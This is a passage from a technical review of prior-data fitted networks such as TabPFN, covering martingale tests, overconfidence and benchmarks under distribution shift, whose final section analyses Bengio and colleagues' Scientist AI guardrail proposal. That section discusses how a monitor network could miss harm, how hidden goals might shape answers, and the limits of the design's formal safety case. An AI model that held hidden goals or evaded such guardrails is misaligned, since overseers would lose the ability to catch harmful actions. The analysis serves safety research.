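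Ng and colleagues switched this sharpening off and tested a weaker condition, which allows some drift as long as its total stays finite. They started from 100 rows with two features and let TabPFN add up to 1,000 labels. The total drift kept growing, which suggests that TabPFN fails even this weaker condition, but they warn that in runs this long the individual changes are too small to separate from rounding errors in the network. They also report that Nagler and Rügamer (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, found that TabPFN fails the test. Nagler and Rügamer therefore use its forecast only as a starting point and continue with an update rule that satisfies the property exactly.

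Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) used the test to ask whether in-context learning in large language models is Bayesian, and Ng and colleagues cite their paper among those showing that the predictions of such models need not form a martingale. A language model's failure on the test is weak evidence about PFNs, because language models are trained to predict text rather than to approximate a posterior over tasks, and their predictions depend on the order of the examples.

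Passing the test does not make a forecast reliable, because the true data never enter it. The exact posterior over coins with biases 0.3 and 0.6 passes at every context size, even as it grows sure of the wrong answer about a fair coin. An even simpler rule, which forecasts heads with the share of heads so far, also passes:

$$\frac{k + k/n}{n+1} = \frac{k}{n}.$$

After three heads in three tosses, this rule is certain that every later toss will be a head.

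Ng and colleagues compared TabPFN with a version of the share-of-heads rule as ways of measuring uncertainty about regression coefficients. This version, known as the Bayesian bootstrap, draws every new row from the rows it already has. With each method, they extended a dataset by 500 rows, fitted a linear or logistic model to all the rows, and repeated this 100 times. The spread of the coefficients gave a 95% region. They tested both methods on seven synthetic linear problems with 20 rows each, some with heavy-tailed or uneven noise. The Bayesian bootstrap was badly overconfident even though it passes the martingale test exactly, and its regions contained the true coefficients in only 46% to 66% of trials. TabPFN, which probably fails the test, was too cautious, with regions that contained the true coefficients in at least 99% of trials.

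TabPFN's regions did less well in classification, where their coverage ranged from 78% to 100% over 14 problems. Coverage was lowest on synthetic data in which the link between the features and the label probability did not match the fitted model.

Failure is also ambiguous. It can come from poor approximation, deliberate sharpening or limited numerical precision, but also from an exact Bayesian calculation if the prior links the features to the labeling rule.

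### When the features reveal the labeling rule

Suppose a prior contains two equally likely tasks. In task A, the feature is 0 in 80% of rows and every label is 1. In task B, the feature is 0 in 20% of rows and every label is 0. If the context is empty, a query with feature 0 has an 80% chance of belonging to task A, so the best forecast gives label 1 a probability of 0.8, even though the network has received no labels. Kobialka and colleagues call a prior separable if it draws the feature distribution and the labeling rule independently, which this one does not.

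With $t$ for the task, the effect of the query's features follows from Bayes' rule:

$$
\begin{aligned}
p(t\mid D,x) &\propto p(t\mid D)\,p(x\mid t),\\
p(y\mid x,D) &= \mathbb{E}_{t\mid D}\big[p(y\mid x,t)\big] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{t\mid D}\big(p(y\mid x,t),\,p(x\mid t)\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{t\mid D}\big[p(x\mid t)\big]}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line adds the query's features to the evidence about the task. The second line averages the tasks' forecasts with the new weights and splits the average of a product into a product of averages plus a covariance. The first term of the result leaves out the query's features as evidence about the task, and the second term corrects for this. In the example, the first term is 0.5 and the correction is $0.15/0.5 = 0.3$.

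The same example fails the martingale test. The query stays at feature 0, where the forecast is 0.8, and a researcher adds a row with feature 1. The forecast for that row's label is 0.2, because feature 1 is evidence for task B. A sampled label of 1 would prove task A and raise the query's forecast to 1, while a label of 0 would lower it to 0. The expected new forecast is therefore 0.2 instead of 0.8, even though there is no approximation error. This happens because the researcher chose the new row's feature by hand, but the calculation uses it as evidence about the task. If the entire row is instead sampled from the model, given the query, the expected new forecast equals the original one. Kobialka and colleagues found substantial drift of this kind in exact predictors over 2,000 contexts from a prior with two clusters of points.

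In priors built from causal graphs, the distribution of the features can indicate how uncertain the label is. Suppose variable A has variance 1 and variable B equals 3A plus noise of variance 1. If B is the label, the feature has variance 1 and the label's variance given the feature is 1. If A is the label, the feature has variance 10 and the label's variance given the feature is only 0.1. In such a prior, the spread of the feature column alone indicates how narrow the intervals should be. Kobialka and colleagues prove that this kind of dependence arises in linear causal models generally when the prior picks the label variable at random. Rescaling each column would remove the cue in this example, but correlations among several features could still provide one.

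Experiments confirmed that a trained network uses the query's features as evidence about the task, as the first section described. The resulting correction to its prediction was largest when both rows in the context had the same label, because the query then helped to show where the other class was. A control network trained on the same inputs, but with each query's label drawn from a task chosen without regard to the query's features, showed no correction. Comparing the ordinary network with a posterior that ignores this evidence would have made its error look about 95 times larger than it was.

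Using features as evidence can help on real data. In another experiment, Kobialka and colleagues trained a network to accept extra unlabeled rows. On 150 real classification datasets, it was on average 0.63 percentage points more accurate than a matched network without the extra rows. The gain disappeared when they shuffled each column of those rows separately, so the network was using relationships between the columns.

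When the prior contains no task that fits both the features and the labels, the exact posterior can concentrate on one that fits the features well but the labels badly. In one of the constructions that Kobialka and colleagues use to prove this, the true features and labels are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution. Task A has the correct label distribution but centers the features on 4.24, while task B has the correct feature distribution but centers the labels on 4. Task A misfits the data by 9 nats per row and task B by 8, so with several hundred rows the posterior almost always concentrates on B. The resulting 95% interval for the labels runs from about 2 to 6, which is the same width as the correct interval, but it covers only 2% of the labels.

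This result is about exact posteriors. Kobialka and colleagues did not measure the tradeoff in a trained network, and they say they don't know whether the link between features and labels helps or hurts the released PFNs. A related problem arises when someone chooses the inputs by hand, as engineers do when they use a PFN to decide which experiment to run next, because the network treats those inputs as if the task had generated them.

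### Growing confidence in a wrong answer

If a network follows its posterior, it puts more weight on the nearest task in the prior as it sees more data from an unfamiliar task. The stated interval then shrinks toward the nearest task's noise level, which may be small, as in the first version of the steep line, or large enough to cover the misfit, as in the second. Under the task-diversity account, the same reasoning applies and only the prior changes. A network trained on many tasks should be less overconfident about a task that lies between them, but this training doesn't protect it from overconfidence on tasks outside the wider distribution.

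On the competition account, the network mixes two forecasts using weights that don't depend on the context. Suppose the memorizing predictor has a weight of 0.2. On an unfamiliar urn, that predictor eventually puts nearly all its probability on the closest urn from training, so a fifth of the forecast stays based on the wrong urn however many balls the network observes. The error would level off rather than come to dominate the forecast.

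A general learning procedure need not be overconfident. Nagler showed that predictions become steadier as the context grows, although their bias can remain, but steady predictions can still have wide intervals. A procedure that pools the labels of similar rows would include the spread of those labels in its output, so its intervals would stay wide wherever the labels differ.

Few measurements exist for trained networks, and their results are mixed. Feder and Urbanke's transformer reproduced the exact predictor's large excess loss after 1,024 symbols, so its probabilities remained about as wrong as the posterior's. On Müller and colleagues' sloping waves, the exact posterior converged on a wrong solution and the network did not, though they report only the network's mean. TabPFN came closest to growing overconfidence on Ackley, where quadrupling the number of rows shrank its intervals by more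 than half and doubled the penalty for misses. But the penalty was then only moderately above the 19% yardstick, and the overall score improved.

None of these studies measures how a PFN's coverage changes as the context grows on a task known to lie outside its prior. One could test this on the steep line with two small networks, one trained with fixed noise and the other with noise at every level. If both networks match their posteriors, the coverage of 95% intervals should stay at a little over a third for the first and approach 95% for the second.

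## How TabPFN and its successors do on data unlike their prior

There is no formula for the density of a real table under TabPFN's prior, so researchers cannot compute the exact posterior for such a table or be certain whether it lies outside the prior. They can only compare a network's predictions with the true labels and with other methods' predictions.

Studies test TabPFN and its successors on proxies for data unlike their prior. Some take the context from one population and the queries from another. Others use data from fields far from ordinary tables, or tables larger than those used in pretraining. None of these proxies guarantees that the task is outside the prior.

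Published size limits can mislead, although size looks like the easiest proxy to measure. *TabPFN-3* lists 100,000 rows and 2,000 features for TabPFN-2.5, but these figures mark the range in which the developers have validated strong performance, not the sizes that occurred in pretraining. The difference is clearer for TabICL, which was trained on tables with at most 100 features but accepts up to 500, according to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026). The most direct test of size is still Nagler's simulation, in which the first TabPFN's bias stopped falling at about 1,000 examples.

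### A shift between context and query

Context and query rows can come from different populations even when the prior contains the task. For example, a bank could supply wealthy borrowers as context and ask for predictions about poor ones, while the same ordinary rule links income to repayment in both groups. A table can also follow a rule very unlike those in the prior while its context and query rows come from the same population.

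In July 2026, Loza and colleagues tested nine models on datasets from TableShift, a benchmark in which the test population differs from the training population. The models were TabPFN versions 2, 2.5, 2.6 and 3, two versions of TabICL, Mitra, LimiX and Google's TabFM, all run with default settings.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | What shifts | Context rows | Drop in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
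| Childhood Lead | High lead levels in a child's blood | Household poverty | 11,807 | Largest |
| HELOC | Repayment of a home equity credit line | Share of each label | 2,220 | Intermediate |
| Voting | Turnout in US elections | Queries come from Southern states | 37,548 | Smallest |

AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060, depending on the type of shift. Loza and colleagues write that every model did worse on shifted queries than on ordinary ones, but some of the drops they report are negative, which would mean an improvement. TabFM and LimiX have no results for the Voting data because they needed too much computation.

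Models that did better on ordinary queries mostly did better on shifted ones too, but HELOC was an exception. The two TabICL models had middling scores on its ordinary queries but the highest scores on its shifted ones, and Mitra fell furthest. However, the ranking on ordinary HELOC queries may be largely due to chance, because that test has only 278 rows. At an AUC of 0.72, the standard error is at least 0.03, and the models' scores all lay between 0.70 and 0.74.

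The drops are hard to interpret. AUC doesn't depend on how common each class is, so a change in HELOC's label proportions alone would not have changed a fixed predictor's AUC, apart from noise. The shifted groups may also be harder to predict. Loza and colleagues could have tested how accurate the models can be on a shifted group by giving them a context from that group, but they did not. They also ran no tree ensembles, so their results can't show whether PFNs lose more or less than conventional methods.

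Other shifts cause much larger losses. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tested TabPFN-2.5 and TabICLv2 under 14 shifts, half in ordinary tables and half in images or text that another network had first turned into columns of numbers. Accuracy fell by 83.5 percentage points on Covertype, a table of forest types, so it must have ended at 16.5% or less. It fell by 15.6 points on heart-disease records and rose by 9.4 points on Adult, a table of census incomes.

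Nguyen and colleagues also built a detector that warns of harmful shifts without new labels. It briefly retrains the network's output layers to contradict the network's own predictions on the new rows while still predicting a set of labeled rows correctly. Doing both is easier when the new rows differ from the labeled ones. With the better of the two networks for each dataset, the detector caught at least 99% of the batches in six of the seven harmful shifts. But it raised false alarms on nearly every batch of a bank-marketing table where accuracy fell by only 4.4 points. Because the detector sets its alarm threshold on rows from the same population as the context, it should rarely raise an alarm when a table's context and queries come from the same population, even if the prior would never produce such a table.

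### When people respond to the model

A deployed model can itself cause a shift. If applicants learn that a lender rewards a high reported income, some will report more. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data*, simulated this behavior. Each simulated person replaces their features $x$ with the features $x'$ that maximize

$$f(x') - \lambda\, c(x, x'),$$

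where $f$ is the model's score, $c$ is the cost of the change and $\lambda$ sets how much that cost matters. The label stays the same, so a bad credit risk remains one. In the tests, 80% of the queries came from people who had changed their features this way, while the ordinary context contained only unchanged rows. The table gives average accuracy over seven datasets.

| Method | Before manipulation | After manipulation | Drop in points |
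|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 86.4% | 81.2% | 5.2 |
| CatBoost | 85.4% | 81.4% | 4.0 |
| XGBoost | 85.2% | 81.3% | 3.9 |
| LightGBM | 84.8% | 82.0% | 2.8 |
| TabPFN-2.5 with manipulated examples in its context | 86.0% | 85.8% | 0.1 |

TabPFN started ahead of the three tree ensembles and ended slightly behind them. A fair comparison tests each model on people who respond to that model's scores, because manipulation aimed at TabPFN would hurt TabPFN most.

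Lv and colleagues attribute the drop to tasks that the prior lacks. They define the uncovered mass $\delta$ as the probability that a manipulated task lies outside the prior's support over tasks. They then claim that, under a separation condition, every method's average error stays above a constant times $\delta$, however much data it receives. This can't be right as stated, because it holds only for methods whose answers can't leave the range that the prior allows. For example, if the quantity of interest is the share of positive labels, and this share is higher in every uncovered task than in any task of the prior, anyone could still estimate it by counting.

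The last row of the table suggests a simpler explanation, that most of the loss came from the mismatch between context and query. For this version, Lv and colleagues added manipulated copies of some context rows, with their true labels, to the context. Accuracy recovered almost completely, even though they didn't change the weights or the prior. The fix requires a guess about how people will respond, but accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points when that guess was noisy, incomplete or simplified.

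### Pixels, letters and loans

*Tabular foundation models for non-tabular tasks* (Nakerst, Brennan and colleagues, August 2026) tested TabPFN-3 on data that people don't usually treat as tables. Each image became a row of pixel values, and each word a row of letter codes from 1 for *a* to 26 for *z*.

| Task | Columns | Largest context | Accuracy of TabPFN-3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 784 | 20,000 images | 98.6% | Above LightGBM, below a simple convolutional network |
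| French or German word | 15 | 20,000 words | 88.2% | About 3 points below LightGBM |
| Photographs in 100 classes (Tiny ImageNet) | 12,288 | 10,000 images | 11.2% | Guessing gives 1% |

On the words, TabPFN-3 led with up to 100 examples per language, but LightGBM led from 500 onward. The best version of LightGBM treated the letters as unordered categories, which suits the task because alphabetical order has little to do with language. A version that used the same numerical codes as TabPFN-3 also overtook TabPFN-3.

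On the photographs, TabPFN-3 left about half the pixel values unused, because it works on subsets of columns and limits how many subsets it processes. Compressing each image to 200 combined features let the model use every feature but added only about 2 points. Nakerst and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the lack of a spatial prior. TabPFN treats the columns as an unordered set, while a convolutional network has built into it which pixels are neighbors.

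Nakerst and colleagues attribute the good results to pretraining on causal graphs, but they tested no network without it. Shaheen and colleagues pretrained a network only on MNIST, without causal graphs, and it transferred in the opposite direction, from pixels to house prices. Nakerst and colleagues also consider tens of thousands of rows to be beyond TabPFN's intended size, but TabPFN-3's limit is 100,000 rows with 2,000 features, so the digits and words are well within it.

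Baesens and colleagues ran a much larger comparison with conventional methods, using 14 datasets of loan defaults and 7 that record the share of each loan that the lender lost after a default. These shares tend to cluster near 0 and 1, because lenders often recover almost everything or almost nothing. Baesens and colleagues suspected that synthetic priors might not match such data. They tuned the conventional methods and left the pretrained ones at their default settings. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in losses that a model explains.

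| Method | Defaults, mean AUC | Losses, mean $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.764 | 0.537 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.760 | 0.530 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 0.757 | 0.531 |
| CatBoost, the best tree ensemble | 0.750 | 0.487 |

The newest PFNs therefore had their largest lead on the data that seemed most likely to differ from their prior. But many of the loss datasets are also small, which favors PFNs. When Baesens and colleagues cut the loss datasets to 130 rows, TabPFN-3 had an $R^2$ of 0.449 and CatBoost 0.325. With 4,600 rows, the scores were 0.576 and 0.550.

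In another experiment, they removed defaults until the share of rows that were defaults fell from 15% to 0.25%. TabPFN-3's lead in AUC grew from about 0.01 to 0.035. CatBoost was untuned in both experiments.

In the same comparison, TabPFN-3 underestimated the average default rate in all 14 datasets, which matters to a bank that uses the predicted probabilities directly. The original TabPFN was among the weakest methods for predicting defaults. If a dataset had more than 99 features, every method received at most 99 principal components, which are mixtures of the original columns. This may have put the tree ensembles at a disadvantage, because trees split on one column at a time and often do worse with mixtures.

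TabPFN also kept its average lead over XGBoost when researchers distorted the data. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares the two on 49 classification datasets, first clean and then under eight distortions, such as padding with noise. On clean data, TabPFN averaged 0.854 and XGBoost 0.828. Across the eight distortions, TabPFN's average lead ranged from 0.014 to 0.046. Under the most damaging one, TabPFN fell to 0.756 and XGBoost to 0.737, and the 95% interval for the difference included zero. The two methods lost similar amounts under most distortions, so much of this vulnerability isn't specific to PFNs.

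### Changing the prior

Developers have tried widening the prior so that fewer tables fall outside it. *Mitra* (2025) presents a model pretrained on data from a mixture of causal models and generators that use decision trees, random forests or boosted trees. Its developers report leading results in classification and regression. According to Baesens and colleagues, the mixture improved networks with two kinds of attention, which suggests that the benefit comes from the prior rather than from one architecture.

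Mitra did worse in independent tests. It was among the weakest methods for predicting defaults and came last of 27 methods for predicting losses, with a mean $R^2$ of 0.166. $R^2$ has no lower limit, so a few very bad results could explain much of the low average. Mitra's limit of 10,000 context rows could have affected at most two of the seven loss datasets, since the other five are smaller than that. The trees in Mitra's prior are unlikely to be the cause, since TabICLv2 also has trees in its prior and came close to the top.

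Other developers pretrain on real tables. Real-TabPFN is the second version of TabPFN with further pretraining on real tables and the same architecture, so comparing the two nearly isolates the effect of the data. Both ranked in the middle for defaults, which suggests that real tables made little difference there. TabDPT, which trains only on real tables, ranked fifth for losses, just behind CatBoost.

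Loza and colleagues found similar performance drops under distribution shift for models pretrained on real data and models pretrained on synthetic data, but their comparison can't establish whether the type of pretraining data matters. Their real-data group includes the TabPFN versions, which they misclassified, and TabFM, which they themselves describe as trained on synthetic datasets.

Pretraining on real tables also risks exposing a model to its test data. *FTFM* (2026) describes a model pretrained partly on TabDPT's collection of real tables. The model's developers removed every table that overlapped with two standard benchmarks, leaving 108 of the 123. Baesens and colleagues checked their credit data for such overlap and found little.

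Adding shifts to the prior has produced mixed results. Drift-Resilient TabPFN was trained on causal models that change over time. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, every harmful shift remained harmful for this model, and accuracy was measurably worse on three image datasets. On Lv and colleagues' manipulated data, it averaged 81.9%, slightly above TabPFN-2.5's 81.2%. The shifts in these studies may differ in kind from those it was trained on.

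In *Shaping the Prior*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence about the prior. They trained the same small network repeatedly, each time on 40,000 synthetic datasets, and changed only the program that generated the data. Their basic prior draws each task from one of several families, including small neural networks, decision trees and Gaussian processes. A hybrid version combines several families within one task. They tested the networks on two benchmarks with 52 datasets in total.

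| Prior | AUC on TabArena | AUC on OpenML-CC18 |
|---|---|---|
| Original TabPFN | 0.576 | 0.519 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.791 | 0.724 |
| One family per task | 0.788 | 0.741 |
| Several families within a task | 0.834 | 0.823 |
| One family per task, with missing values, outliers and other flaws | 0.832 | 0.813 |
| One family per task, with shifts between context and query | 0.801 | 0.781 |

Combining families within a task helped most, and realistic flaws in the data helped almost as much. Adding shifts improved the basic prior, but when Bouadi and colleagues added them to a prior with both single-family and hybrid tasks, AUC fell from 0.832 to 0.819 on one benchmark and from 0.831 to 0.806 on the other. They did not test on shifted data, where training on shifts would be most likely to help.

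The scores show what a small network can learn from relatively little pretraining, and the ranking of priors could change with more. The original TabPFN's prior was almost useless at this scale, since an AUC of 0.519 is barely better than guessing. The released model, however, learned a great deal from far more datasets. Bouadi and colleagues work for a company that develops such models, and nobody has yet repeated their comparison independently.

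### Wider coverage or a better procedure

A richer prior could help in two ways. It could generate tasks closer to the real tables, or it could force the network to learn a procedure that works on many tasks, including ones still outside the prior. Bouadi and colleagues trained every network on the same number of datasets, so their gains came from the kinds of task rather than the number of datasets. But the rules behind their test tables are unknown, so we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

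They measured how closely synthetic tables resembled four real ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, their full prior scored between 0.852 and 0.949 and TabICLv2's scored between 0.838 and 0.937. Their prior led by at most 0.014 on any table. Such small differences seem unlikely to explain an AUC gain of 0.10 on OpenML-CC18. However, the measure covers only the distributions of single columns and the correlations among features. It leaves out how the label depends on the features, which probably matters most for prediction.

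Comparisons between released models are even less informative on this point. Baesens and colleagues note that the models differ in architecture, preprocessing and use of retrieval as well as in their prior. TabPFN-3, for example, makes its final classification by retrieving labels from similar context rows, a general procedure that its developers built into the architecture. Baesens and colleagues recommend experiments with smaller networks, tasks with known rules and controlled changes to the context.

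One such experiment would train one small network only on causal-model tasks and another on the same number of datasets, half of them from tree ensembles. Researchers would then test both on new tree tasks and on periodic functions, which neither prior contains. If training on trees only widens coverage, the second network should do better on tree tasks but not on periodic functions. If it gives the network a better procedure, the second network should do better on both. Earlier results make either outcome plausible. Networks pretrained on a single table transferred well to very different ones, but adding linear tasks did not improve predictions on curves.

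Researchers could run the same test with realistic features by keeping the columns of a real credit table and replacing its labels with ones from a rule they choose, first from within the prior and then increasingly far from it. Tuned tree ensembles would receive the same data. The PFNs' lead should shrink as the rule moves away from the prior if it comes from coverage, but much of it should remain if it comes from a better general procedure.

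## What the findings mean for safety designs built on a trained posterior

Some researchers hope to make advanced AI safer by training a network to approximate a Bayesian posterior, as a PFN does, but over statements about the whole world. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) worry that imitating people and maximizing reward can both give an AI goals that nobody chose. They propose Scientist AI, which only estimates how probable statements are. Its world model proposes causal theories that explain the observed data. A network called the inference machine then outputs the probability of a candidate answer to a question, averaged over the theories by their posterior weights. This is a posterior predictive distribution with theories in place of tasks. The network can train on synthetic data from the world model, much as a PFN trains on datasets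 from its prior.

One planned use of the network is as a guardrail that would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action causes harm. The system would block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold. LawZero, a nonprofit whose research Yoshua Bengio leads, has since published a formal safety case for the design, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026).

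### One correct answer per question

A hidden goal can influence an answer only if there is some choice about what to answer. If several probabilities scored equally well in training, a network could favor the one that led people to act in a certain way. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues therefore want an objective with a single best answer to every question. In the 2026 version, the training objective $J$ satisfies

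$$J(P_n) = 0, \qquad J(Q) > 0 \ \text{ for every } Q \neq P_n,$$

where $P_n$ is the exact posterior given $n$ records and $Q$ is the network's full set of answers. A network at the minimum has no freedom left.

Contradictory questions are an exception. If a question assumes something with probability zero, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, so any answer satisfies the objective. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose detecting and rejecting such questions.

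When forecasts are self-fulfilling, more than one can be correct. Suppose that publishing a 5% forecast for a bank run keeps depositors calm, so the probability really is 5%, while publishing a 90% forecast starts a panic that makes 90% correct. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues train the network to predict what would follow if a given forecast were published, which has only one answer for each forecast. Separate code, which people can audit, chooses which forecast to publish.

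Both papers acknowledge that real training stops short of the minimum. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues warn that the system may overlook whole groups of good theories or get the details of a theory slightly wrong. They would put confidence intervals around the probabilities and make the guardrail stricter when the intervals are wide. They would also let the system spend extra time generating explanations before it answers unfamiliar or adversarial questions. They expect the errors to shrink as computing power grows, because the supply of synthetic data is unlimited.

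Bengio, Richardson and colleagues explicitly assume that, as training continues, the network's answers approach the posterior's on all but a vanishing share of the questions that users ask. They add that the network may still be overconfident on some rare questions after any finite amount of training.

### How strongly training favors the minimum

The regression experiments show that training may not reach the minimizer of the loss even when that minimizer is unique. Past the task diversity threshold, the networks stayed close to ridge regression even on their training tasks, although dMMSE was the unique minimizer. They may have lacked capacity or only needed longer training.

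How far this applies to Scientist AI depends on the world model. Networks that received a new task for every sequence approached the relevant posterior, and an inference machine would resemble them if the world model kept producing new theories. If the world model instead repeated the same few thousand theories, the inference machine would resemble a regression network with a finite M. It might then settle on the posterior of some wider family of theories that nobody specified.

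Uniqueness also says nothing about how much a wrong answer costs. Suppose the exact posterior gives an action a 50% chance of causing harm, and the network says 1%. With log loss, this error costs

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 1.6 \text{ nats},$$

multiplied by that question's share of training. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues require safety questions as a group to receive some minimum share. If a tenth of training were spread evenly over a trillion such questions, making this error on 10,000 of them would raise the average loss by less than two billionths of a nat. The posterior would still be the only minimizer, but the direct pressure to correct the errors would be negligible. The network's answers would depend almost entirely on what it had learned from similar questions.

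### Possible questions that training never covers

Rejecting contradictory questions still leaves some of the network's answers unconstrained by the training loss. The steep line with noisy labels involves no contradiction and has exactly one Bayesian forecast, but pretraining never produces such data, so in practice the loss doesn't determine the network's answer.

In such gaps, the networks' behavior depended on their architecture, a preference for simple predictors, the length of training and, in the experiment with 100 small networks, the random seed alone. LawZero writes in *Goals Without Authors*, an essay about current AI models, that explicit intentions do not fully determine a neural network's behavior. The same is true of a network trained toward a posterior. The UK's AI Security Institute treats the problem as general, warning in *Learning Theory*, part of its research agenda,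 that a model can do well on its training loss and still act unsafely in a different setting.

Comparing independently trained networks could expose some of these cases. Hülskamp and colleagues found that such networks disagreed more on datasets outside the prior's support, so a guardrail could block an action whenever several networks gave very different estimates. But this would miss errors that all the networks share. For example, the eight best networks in Müller and colleagues' study all predicted waves that were too tall.

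Extra time for explanations might help a model by letting it break an unfamiliar question into familiar ones. The regression networks and PFNs can't be used to test this, because they answer in a single pass. The closest evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who found that networks handled new combinations of tasks better when their contexts showed the component tasks first.

### What the networks did instead

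When the networks deviated from the exact posterior, they usually moved toward a standard estimator, such as ridge regression or a nearest-neighbor rule, which often made them more accurate. But the networks of Yadlowsky and colleagues became erratic on sums of lines and waves.

A network that departs from the exact posterior loses the guarantee even if its predictions are more accurate, because Bengio, Richardson and colleagues define safety relative to the posterior, not to the truth. The departure can still make a guardrail safer. Suppose every theory in the prior gives some kind of action at most a 1% chance of causing harm, while the true rate is 10%. The exact posterior's estimate stays at or below 1% however many accidents occur, but a network that had learned to estimate the rate from past accidents would approach 10%. A network that fell back on nearest neighbors, however, might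 rate a new kind of attack as harmless because it looked like harmless requests.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues rule out the 1% case by assuming the prior contains a correct causal model of the world. They find this plausible because their theories can be programs of any length. They separately assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total risk acceptable.

### How rare a harmful pattern would be

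The 2026 paper has another argument, which doesn't require training to reach the minimum. It calls a network dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, as judged by the exact posterior. The central theorem is

$$\Pr(\text{the network is dangerous at step } t) \;\le\; C \cdot R.$$

$R$ is the share of dangerous networks among randomly initialized networks with about the same loss, at the loss level where that share is largest. $C$ is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share at any loss level. The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends on whether $C \cdot R$ is small. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that it is but do not measure it. They expect $R$ to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and $C$ to be modest because training never rewards a network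 for the consequences of its answers.

They illustrate $R$ with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users over 100 critical turns each, the guardrail has to make 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1% of networks made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be $0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$. The theorem itself does not assume independence.

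The regression networks show how misleading the figure that assumes independent errors could be. A network that computes ridge regression differs from dMMSE on millions of sequences, and all these deviations are coordinated because they come from one simple rule. Independent errors would never produce this pattern, and the training loss penalizes it, yet networks past the threshold reliably developed it. The theorem's algebra holds for any set of networks, so for this set $C \cdot R$ must be about 1 or more, which makes the bound useless. Similarly, if one network in a thousand had a general tendency to underestimate harm that builds up slowly, that tendency alone could produce all 10,000 errors in the chatbot example.

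Bengio, Richardson and colleagues recognize this weakness in an appendix, where they note that their estimate of rarity can fail if the harmful deviations lie in directions where a large volume of networks has nearly the same loss. Carroll and colleagues measured a closely related property of regression networks with the local learning coefficient. The estimate's reliability therefore depends mainly on whether some harmful pattern is also simple for a network to learn. Ridge regression shows that an unrewarded pattern can be simple, but ridge regression also fits the data well, and a harmful pattern might not.

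Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that hidden goals in particular add complexity, because a theory that includes one needs a longer description. Ten extra bits of description lower a theory's prior probability by a factor of 1,024. The regression results give this argument some support, since networks often behaved like the simpler predictor even when the more complex one had a lower loss. But 10 bits is about 7 nats, so a theory that predicted each of 1,000 records 0.007 nats better would offset the penalty. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues reply that a hidden goal would make predictions worse, because planning uses computation that the network needs for accuracy. The preference for simplicity may also weaken with scale, since Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks penalized complexity less.

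None of the regression or PFN experiments found goal-directed behavior, and none was designed to elicit it. A regression network outputs a number, which researchers compare with the right answer. That number doesn't affect the data the network receives next, so the network has no opportunity to steer anything. Finding no hidden aims in these experiments is therefore weak evidence that a general-purpose predictor would have none. The experiments also provide no evidence that a goal would shape the behavior that training left open, because every case had a simpler explanation.

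Researchers could test the rarity argument on a small scale without involving goals. They could pretrain several hundred networks on a prior that produces slopes above 2 only once in a million datasets, and count how many underestimate those slopes by at least half. If most did, coordinated underestimates of rare, severe cases would be common even in networks without goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues suggest a similar test for their own design, which is to search for dangerous networks among independent runs with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that such networks are rare, but the researchers point out that finding few would not prove it.

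### From small regressions to a general-purpose predictor

The regression experiments used small networks, mostly on tasks where a formula gives the correct forecast. Scientist AI would have to judge statements in ordinary language, including statements about people's intentions, and nobody could calculate the exact posterior to check its judgments.

Much of the design also has not been built. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues plan to build on generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to sample theories in proportion to their prior probability times their likelihood. They report that researchers have so far used GFlowNets only on theories short enough for networks much smaller than the largest AI models. The 2026 paper relies on turning raw text into statements marked as facts or claims someone made. It lists requirements for this step but provides no finished algorithm. AISI lists the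 choice of prior and the limitations of GFlowNets among the agenda's open problems.

The numbers from the regression experiments, such as the task diversity threshold, can't be carried over to Scientist AI, but the experiments still provide a counterexample to the argument that a unique minimum determines what a network learns. If a unique minimum did not determine what an eight-layer network learned about linear regression, it can't be sufficient by itself for a larger network with a harder problem. Scale could help, since more layers brought PFNs closer to the exact posterior, but it could also hurt, since a larger network has more ways to fit the same training data.

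The version of Scientist AI that could arrive soonest has the least theoretical support. In the short term, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues plan to fine-tune an existing language model as a guardrail. The formal safety case assumes a predictor that does not start from a pretrained language model, so it doesn't cover this version. The guardrail would start as a network trained to imitate people, and that training is one of the sources of unwanted goals that Scientist AI is meant to avoid.
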